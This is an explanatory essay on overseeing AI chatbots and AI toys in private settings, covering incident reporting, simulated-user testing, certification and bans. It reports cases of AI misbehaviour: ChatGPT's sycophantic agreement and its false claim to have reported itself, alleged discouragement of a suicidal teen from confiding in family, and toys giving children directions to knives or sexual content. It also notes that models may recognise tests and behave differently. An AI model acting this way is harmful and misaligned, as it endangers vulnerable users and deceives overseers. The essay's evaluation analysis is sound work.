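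Incident records for AI-enabled devices are sparse and uneven. Babic and colleagues linked 823 FDA-cleared devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. No report included the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports were marked as deaths, but neither described a death caused by the device.

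A system can have a serious fault even if few incidents are reported. One system that sends patients' heart readings and alarms to clinicians had only two reports, both about emergency alerts that never reached the right people. Babic and colleagues also point out that some faults can't be detected from any single case. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of a disease and he turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from his case alone whether the estimate was wrong.

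Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports on 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found none for 826 devices. Of the 43 devices that had already been recalled or were recalled later, 22 had no report in either source. They matched reports by device and manufacturer names, so they may have missed some, but a lack of reports was clearly weak evidence that a device had no problems.

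### Why reports cannot give a rate

Let N be the number of conversations people have with a toy, p the share that cause harm, and v the share of those harms that somebody reports. If every report is genuine and nobody reports the same harm twice, the expected number of reports is

R = Npv.

Suppose two toys each have 20 reports:

| | Bear | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 1 million | 100 million |
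| Share of harms reported (v) | 50% | 2% |
| Actual harms | 40 | 1,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 conversations | 4 | 1 |

The owl has harmed 25 times as many children, but the bear is four times as dangerous per conversation. A regulator who sees only the two totals cannot know either fact. If the owl's reports doubled next year, the cause might be a fault, higher sales or a television program about talking toys.

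The company can publish N without reading anything, but v is much harder to find. The inspector general could estimate v for hospitals because reviewers read patients' medical records and found harms that staff had not recorded. Doing the same for an AI in a child's bedroom would mean reading the conversations.

Comparing reports from two separate channels can sometimes provide an estimate of total harms. Suppose parents report 20 harms and pediatricians report 15, with three in both lists. Parents reported three of the doctors' 15 cases, or 20%. If they report the same share of all harms, their 20 reports imply about 100 harms. But a parent who takes a child to the doctor is probably also more likely to complain to the company. The lists would then overlap too much, and the estimate would be too low. Someone also has to match reports of the same event, which is harder once names are removed.

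Reports do establish a minimum. Twenty confirmed and separate reports mean at least 20 harms, whatever v may be.

### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

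The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, the space agency NASA has received the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker describes what happened and gives contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender to clarify it.
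3. They return the part with the sender's identity and remove details that could identify the people involved.
4. The anonymous account may go into a public database, and NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, provided the pilot has a clean recent record.

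An independent receiver of incident reports would also work well for private AI systems. A parent may not trust a toy company to investigate itself, and a nurse may not want her employer to see her complaint. A public health institute or university could take reports about every company's products and notice when several toys built on the same model give the same bad advice. Its staff could also phone a parent and ask what the toy said just before the incident, which is more informative than a form and far less intrusive than logging conversations.

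Reporters would need different protections because they have different fears. The mother may worry that child protection officers will ask about the unlocked cupboard, so a promise not to pass on ordinary household lapses would help her. A toy company's engineer may worry about losing his job, so a law against retaliation would help him. The company should not get immunity for a dangerous product just because one of its employees reported it.

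Incident reports from private settings are harder to anonymize than aviation reports. An account of two planes passing too close is still useful after analysts delete the airline and flight number, but the story someone tells in a therapy conversation may identify them even without a name. The receiver should therefore publish its own short description of the failure and keep the quotations private. Confidentiality also needs an exception, as it has in aviation. If a report about the owl reveals that someone is still hurting a child, the receiver can't just remove her name and file it.

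Most chatbot users lack the training that pilots bring to incident reporting. Pilots know what a normal approach looks like and have a strong interest in landing safely, while few users know what a chatbot should say to someone in despair. NASA also warns that the reports in its much-admired system come from volunteers and don't show how common a problem is.

### Chat records from users and bereaved families

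Some people choose to share the whole conversation, which can reveal a slow change that no short report would describe.

Brooks gave his transcript to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler ran classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop on a sample of 200 of the chatbot's messages, and they marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. OpenAI could have run the same check during the conversation. The transcript also revealed that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have reported itself, which a monitor for dangerous advice would probably miss.

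Rottenberg's parents did not sue. NPR reports that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has instead told the family's story to press the industry to change. Reiley revealed in the New York Times that her daughter had asked the chatbot to help improve her farewell note. Counting only requests for dangerous information would have missed that failure.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning, and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

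OpenAI said in its reply to the lawsuit that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides may be right about what the record contains. Genuine excerpts can still mislead, so an independent expert should review the whole conversation before anyone draws conclusions from part of it.

A complete record can prove that a chatbot said something, but not how often chatbots say it or what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 12 bereaved families release records, and in nine of them the chatbot discouraged the user from confiding in relatives. That 75% covers only families who found the conversations, could open them and were willing to publish them. It leaves out people whose chatbot persuaded them to phone a friend, because their families had no reason to look. To learn whether the discouragement contributed to the deaths, researchers would need records from equally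 distressed users who survived. If the chatbot had discouraged 75% of them too, the comparison would provide no evidence that the discouragement made a difference, though it would still be a fault worth correcting.

The dead also can't consent to sharing their conversations. Reiley had strong reasons to share her daughter's, but her daughter had kept them from everyone she knew. Chatbot companies could ask adult users in advance who, if anyone, may open their records after they die, and whether researchers may study them, though many users would probably never answer.

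How the records were selected matters much less when they are used for tests, because one real conversation is enough. A laboratory can change the names and personal details in a donated conversation, replay the user's side to a new version of the chatbot, and check whether it makes the same mistake.

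## Testing and certification before sale, and bans

A laboratory can test an AI product without asking users to donate their conversations. Testers can buy a talking toy, pretend to be a frightened child for as long as they like, and record everything, because nobody is confiding anything real. If the toy behaves well in these tests, a family could use it at home without anyone listening in. Certification is a formal finding, made by a regulator or independent body on the basis of such tests, that the product met stated requirements when it was examined.

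The step from good behavior in a laboratory to good behavior in a bedroom depends on three premises:

1. The people in the test resemble the people who will use the product.
2. The product does not change after the test.
3. The product behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

A company that keeps logs can check these premises by comparing its test results with what the system does later. In a private setting there may be no logs, or none that anyone is allowed to read, so a false premise could go unnoticed for years.

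### Simulated users

Test users don't have to be people. In simulated-user testing, a second model plays the user and talks to the product. A test of the toy owl, which advises abused children to keep the abuse secret, might go like this:

1. A child psychologist writes a profile of a six-year-old whose uncle hurts her, including what she would say at once and what she would reveal only later.
2. A model plays the girl and responds to whatever the owl says.
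3. The laboratory repeats the conversation with children of other ages and temperaments, who hint at the problem in other ways.
4. Clinicians read the conversations and mark the dangerous replies.

The clinicians can read every word because the girl is fictional. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that a speaker from MIT gave much the same reason for testing mental health chatbots with simulated personas. His group avoids using patients' data and focuses on unusual, difficult cases.

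Simulation also deals with the shortage of relevant conversations. A laboratory can easily run 3,000 conversations, the number needed under the 3/n rule to show that the owl fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these simulated children.

Real children may behave differently. Suppose a share m of them approach the subject in a way that no simulated child did, perhaps by asking whether owls go to prison. A clean test provides no evidence about these children, and in the worst case the owl fails all of them. The upper limit on its failure rate is then

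(1 − m)(3/n) + m.

With m = 0.1 and n = 3,000 simulated conversations, the limit is 10.1%. Raising n to three million would reduce it only to 10.0%. The laboratory would therefore do better to improve its profiles than to run more conversations. That requires knowing how real children talk about abuse. Child protection workers have learned this by interviewing children, so the laboratory doesn't need to record children's conversations with their toys.

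### Changes after a test, and behavior during one

The second premise is usually false for a toy whose model runs in a data center. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026) reports a warning from more than 155 child advocacy groups and experts that a company can change a toy's AI remotely at any time, so the toy could behave very differently tomorrow. Remote attestation can show whether a toy still runs the tested version, but someone must decide what to do about a toy that doesn't.

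As for the third premise, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the software to do this, but a language model might behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, since its training material includes many descriptions of AI tests. Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though less well than people could. A model that can recognize a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but testers who see only good replies can't rule out that a real child would get worse ones.

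The best precaution is to make the test look like ordinary use. Testers can buy the toy in a shop, connect it to a home network, and talk about dinosaurs and bedtime for two hours before mentioning matches. A question about knives in the first minute, in an adult's voice, is much easier to recognize as a test.

### What happened when people tested the toys

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has tested AI toys two years in a row. In 2025 it tested a rocket, a teddy bear and two robots, all marketed for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult subjects, and checked how they behaved in longer conversations, where safeguards tend to weaken.

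The bear, FoloToy's Kumma, did worst. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models. Kumma told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. It also introduced sexual topics that the researchers hadn't raised, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis for California legislators.

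FoloToy suspended sales for a while. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes how several of them had changed or failed to change:

| Toy | Result in 2025 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's Kumma bear | Long sexual conversations and directions to knives and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
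| Alilo's bunny | Sexually explicit answers | Explicit answers again, and directions to bleach, batteries and knives |
| GoLabs' panda | Not among the toys reported | Explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and instructions for lighting a match |
| Ropet's robotic pet | Not among the toys reported | Took photographs in a mode that is supposed to prevent them |

These tests are good evidence that particular faults exist, because even a small sample can reveal a serious one, such as a toy for three-year-olds listing hiding places for knives. The panda's and the bunny's filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so both toys could have passed a short test. PIRG also discovered Ropet's unwanted photographs without anyone having to look at a picture of a child.

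The results also went out of date within a year. A parent who relied on the 2025 report would be wrong about Kumma today, and one who relied on Alilo's promise of a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests would be wrong about the bunny.

A manufacturer could fairly object that PIRG's adult researchers asked some questions no four-year-old would ask, such as those about sexual practices, though small children do ask where things are kept. Differences between testers' and children's questions also limit what a percentage can show. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, found that 27% of AI toys' outputs in its tests were not appropriate for children. That figure estimates how often a child at home hears something inappropriate only if the testers talked to the toys as children do.

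*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on November 6 that campaigners had found at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. The government was investigating one of them, a plush bunny marketed for toddlers. When an adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children spoke to it as a young child would, it gave sexual answers, including one suggesting that a child could consent to being touched. It could also copy a parent's voice.

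Manufacturers may have tested some of the other 27 toys in the campaigners' count without publishing the results, but parents can't tell those toys from untested ones. Removal from sale may also be temporary. Amazon took the bunny down, but another campaign group says it was off sale for only about 48 hours (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). Fifty-two members of Parliament have since asked ministers to stop the sale of such toys until they are proven safe.

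### The FDA's imaginary chatbot

Therapy software has a much fuller testing system than toys do, at least when its maker presents it as a medical device. In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical product. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the product as a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy but is willing to try software at home.

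The committee wanted several kinds of evidence before such a product went on sale. Trials should compare it with something better than a waiting list, because people on a waiting list receive nothing, and should exclude as few patients as possible. They should measure how well patients manage their daily lives as well as their scores on a depression questionnaire, and should report false negatives, the emergencies that the software misses. Members also wanted testing to begin with clinicians supervising and proceed in steps.

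The FDA then described riskier versions of the hypothetical product. Members were uneasy about selling it without a prescription, more uneasy if it also diagnosed people no doctor had seen, and most uneasy if it treated several conditions. For anyone under 22, they wanted large trials run with specialists in children's mental health, and they were strongly uncomfortable with any use without a clinician.

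Clinical trials can use human review because participants can consent to it. In a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. Participants' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially. But if a company sold Therabot for private use without this monitoring, patients would be using a product that the trial had not tested.

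Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research center, said at the meeting that she doubted patients who avoid therapy would heed a product's warnings. Trial participants have agreed to follow a study's procedures, and may be more careful than someone who downloads an app.

### Unpacked

Limbic's Unpacked resembles the FDA's imaginary chatbot but has more human supervision. Since about August 2026, Medicare patients with depression have been able to call it for twenty-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful patterns of thought and behavior. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, considers Unpacked the first generative AI device on the American market to do substantial clinical work.

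The FDA has not authorized Unpacked. Limbic sells it under a pilot program called TEMPO, in which the agency chooses not to enforce some of its usual requirements while selected companies collect evidence from patients. Limbic would later use that evidence to apply for authorization. Innolitics infers that the FDA considers the existing evidence good enough for sale, but acknowledges that the public record doesn't show what the agency examined. The product's sale therefore doesn't mean that the FDA has found it safe and effective.

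A message passes through Limbic's software twice:

1. The software screens what the patient says for signs of danger. If it finds any, it sends the patient to a person instead of the language model.
2. Otherwise, it estimates the patient's state of mind and writes tightly restricted instructions for the model.
3. The model drafts a reply.
4. The software checks whether the draft is safe and clinically sound and whether the model followed its instructions.
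5. Only then does the patient hear the reply.

Limbic's safety checks make many mistakes. On 2,626 messages, the detector for suicidal thoughts and risk to others had an F1 score of 0.69. The detector for harmful or legally impermissible replies scored 0.73 on 1,400 messages. Both sets appear to include messages that Limbic used to adjust the detectors, so the scores could be too high.

The F1 score also leaves out what the FDA's committee most wanted to know. If s is again the share of dangerous messages that the detector catches, and k is the share of its alarms that are correct, then

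F1 = 2sk / (s + k).

A detector with a score of 0.69 could catch anywhere from 53% to 100% of dangerous messages, though if it caught them all it would also raise many false alarms. A patient in danger will often send more than one worrying message, so the detector is probably less likely to miss the patient altogether than to miss any single message.

The evidence about the quality of the therapy is better. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, researchers randomly assigned 227 people with problems such as low mood or worry to one live session with a licensed human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model with Limbic's software around it. Then 22 clinicians trained in CBT rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

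Sessions with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the models alone, and also scored higher than sessions with human therapists. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored above a mark that only the top tenth of the human sessions reached. When the clinicians compared sessions directly, they preferred Limbic's on all seven criteria, including whether they would trust the therapist with their own patients.

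These are impressive results, but the scale measures how competent a session looks in a transcript, not whether patients recovered. The researchers also excluded people who reported a risk of harming themselves. 227 sessions are too few to learn much from about rare disasters. Even if every session had used Limbic's software and none had gone badly, the 3/n rule would allow a failure rate of up to 1.3%.

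Limbic also has evidence from ordinary use. It applied an automated version of the rating scale to 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users, and had experts independently score 128 of the conversations. But 8,435 of the users were seeking general support from a well-being app, and they may differ a lot from an older person with diagnosed depression who calls by telephone.

Limbic handles the difference between test users and patients partly by restricting who may use Unpacked. The product is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, or for frail people over 80. This makes the trial evidence more relevant to the remaining patients, but only if clinicians know which patients to exclude. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, hid her suicidal thoughts from her human therapist and might have passed the screening.

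Clinicians employed by Limbic's medical service also review patients' sessions, receive safety alerts, and can take over treatment. The best-documented therapy AI on the American market therefore still depends on human review. Like a trainee therapist, it is supervised by a clinician who is responsible for the patient. That seems acceptable if patients understand the arrangement, but it means Unpacked provides little evidence about whether testing before sale can replace human review.

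### Approving changes in advance

Companies such as OpenAI retire old models, so a therapy company that builds on them may have to replace the model in its product. The FDA's predetermined change control plan is a compromise between reviewing every new version and trusting the manufacturer. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and which results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as offering an adult product to teenagers, still needs a review.

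A plan for a therapy chatbot might allow a new language model if clinicians rate 200 of its sessions with trained actors at least as highly as the old model's, and if the safety software stops all of 3,000 simulated dangerous replies. The company needs actors because it can't test the new model by replaying old conversations. Once the new model gives a different answer, a real patient would say something different next, so the rest of the recording is no use.

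Limbic's study suggests that such plans could work. It tested four language models, including versions of Claude and Gemini. The models varied in quality on their own but performed about equally well inside Limbic's software. This is evidence that one model can replace another with little loss of ordinary therapeutic skill. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because two models with the same average rating could differ tenfold in how often they endorse a patient's decision to stop taking lithium.

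Speakers at the FDA's meeting disagreed about how well the agency could keep up with systems that change constantly. Zuckerman called evaluating them nearly impossible. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted companies to show before approval how they would control changes in their systems' behavior. He also worried that a company could use its FDA authorization as a defense when an injured patient sued. Nicholas Jacobson, who led Therabot's development, thought developers should do the continual testing themselves while the FDA audits how they do it. Jacobson's proposal is the most practical, though the audits would have to include some surprise tests with simulated patients, because a company that designs and grades its own tests will probably pass them.

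### What a certificate covers, and who pays

In the EU, the CE mark on most toys is the manufacturer's own declaration that the toy meets the law. A manufacturer that follows the official technical standards can check the toy itself. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, a testing organization that a national government has approved. The organization must review the certificate at least every five years and whenever the toy's design or materials change, and must withdraw it if the toy no longer complies. Great Britain has similar rules and accepts the CE mark.

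Those standards deal mainly with choking, chemicals, fire and electricity, so a toy bear that recommends dishwasher tablets can still meet all of them. The EU's new toy regulation will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from digital toys, but it doesn't apply until August 2030.

Marks are also unreliable where nobody checks them. Which?, a British consumer group, bought 23 ordinary toys from online marketplaces and found serious safety problems with 12. Many lacked the legally required markings or had incorrect ones.

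Medical devices face stricter rules. Under the EU's 2017 regulation, most therapy software needs a certificate from a notified body, which inspects the manufacturer at least once a year. The certificate lasts at most five years. Britain has long let the makers of many low-risk software devices certify themselves. These systems cover clinical evidence and the handling of risks, so they come much closer than toy rules to addressing how a chatbot treats someone in despair.

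The manufacturer pays the certifier in all these cases. European manufacturers can also choose among competing notified bodies, which gives those bodies some reason to be lenient. American manufacturers pay fees to the FDA, but they can't take their applications to a rival agency. PIRG doesn't need toy companies' fees or permission, so it is more independent, but it can test only a few toys each year.

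Some certificates cover less than a parent might assume. The Miko 3, a robot for children aged 5 to 10, has a kidSAFE+ COPPA certificate. Its maker cited the certificate in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). COPPA is the American children's privacy law, so the certificate mainly concerns how the company treats children's data and is only weak evidence about what the robot says. Miko also cited its own safety tests and PIRG's 2026 report, which it says named Miko among the platforms with the most consistent safeguards.

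Retailers have started to act as certifiers. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys that PIRG criticized. Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before selling AI toys. According to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, but hasn't explained how it will decide which toys to approve. A retailer can keep a bad toy out of millions of homes faster than any regulator can, but unless it publishes its tests, parents have to trust the retailer instead of the toy's maker.

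### California's ban

California's SB 867 bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or holding one for sale, from January 1, 2027 until January 1, 2031. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The legislature had passed it with one vote against, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*.

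The version that legislators debated in June covered toys that the manufacturer designed or intended for children under 18. The law's final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces, covers physical products "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Many sellers on Amazon advertised a toy for ages 3 and up while setting the listing's official age at 16 to 18. Because the final text includes the word "marketed", the advertisement should be enough to bring the toy under the ban.

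A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts ordinary smart speakers and some video game characters, and a phone app isn't a physical toy. A manufacturer might also argue that a toy bear that forgets each conversation can't sustain a relationship. If a court agreed, the law would give companies a reason to build toys that keep no records.

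Families may keep the toys they already own. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Retailers had asked to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text does not include that condition.

New York's governor signed a five-year ban, effective February 22, 2027, on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. Legislators have proposed a three-year ban in Pennsylvania and a national ban in Congress.

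### Whether to sell what nobody can observe

Regulators normally accept some uncertainty when a product goes on sale because companies can correct faults discovered later. But few faults are discovered in a child's room, and if one can continue for years unnoticed, it is reasonable to require stronger evidence before the first sale. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay similarly argues that companies should show a toy is safe before it reaches children, rather than leaving retailers to remove toys one at a time after each turns out to be harmful.

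It is hard to say how much evidence would be enough. No number of clean tests can prove that a toy never fails, so "until proven safe" needs a numerical limit, such as fewer than one dangerous reply in 100,000 conversations. The coalition also wants evidence about psychological and developmental harm. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, says we won't know all the long-term effects until the first children raised with AI companions grow up. If proving a toy safe requires knowing all those effects, no test before sale can do it.

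SB 867 bans these toys until 2031 regardless of their quality, and the ban ends then whether or not anyone has learned how to test them. Taken literally, the law even forbids a Californian company to manufacture a prototype for a study with consenting families. It would have been better to exempt supervised research and to publish the tests that a toy must pass once the ban ends.

Opponents raised more practical objections. The Civil Justice Association of California argued in June that the definition of a toy was too vague and would encourage lawsuits. The final wording partly addresses this concern.

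A more general objection is that people who can't get a banned product may use something worse. Let h be the rate at which the banned product harms its users, g the rate at which the substitute does, and w the share of users who would switch. The ban reduces this kind of harm only if

h > wg.

Suppose a supervised therapy product harms one in 1,000 users and an unsupervised chatbot harms three in 1,000. Banning the supervised product would reduce harm only if fewer than a third of its users switched to the chatbot. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out any benefits of the banned product.

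For toys, the objection is fairly weak. Most children who can't have a talking bear can play with an ordinary one. Some will talk to ChatGPT on a parent's phone instead, but a parent is more likely to be within earshot. A temporary ban therefore seems justified for young children, given how badly several toys did in simple tests. It is harder to justify for a lonely fifteen-year-old, who can easily find a companion app.

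The objection is much stronger for therapy. Several speakers told the FDA's committee that people already use unregulated chatbots for mental health support because they can't get care. Partly for this reason, Jacobson warned against requiring prescriptions for therapy software.

### State limits on AI therapy

Illinois nevertheless passed such a ban in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They may use it for tasks such as scheduling and, if the client consents, for keeping records. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

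| Law | What it forbids | How long it lasts | What it leaves available |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 867 | Making or selling toys with companion chatbots for under-16s | Until January 1, 2031 | Apps and smart speakers |
| New York's toy law | Making or selling certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under | Five years | Toys for teenagers |
| Illinois's therapy law | AI that conducts therapy, even under a licensed professional | No end date | General chatbots that nobody offers as therapy |

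A clear benefit of the Illinois law is that it stops companies from presenting an untested chatbot as a therapist, which might lead people to trust it more than they should. Utah pursued a similar aim in 2025 with a milder law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and bars companies from selling what users confide.

But whether the Illinois law applies depends on what a company offers, not on how people use its chatbot. The law appears to forbid Unpacked, which has trial evidence, two layers of safety checks and clinicians who can take over, but it does not stop a man in Chicago from confiding in ChatGPT every night, as Rottenberg did, with no clinician involved.
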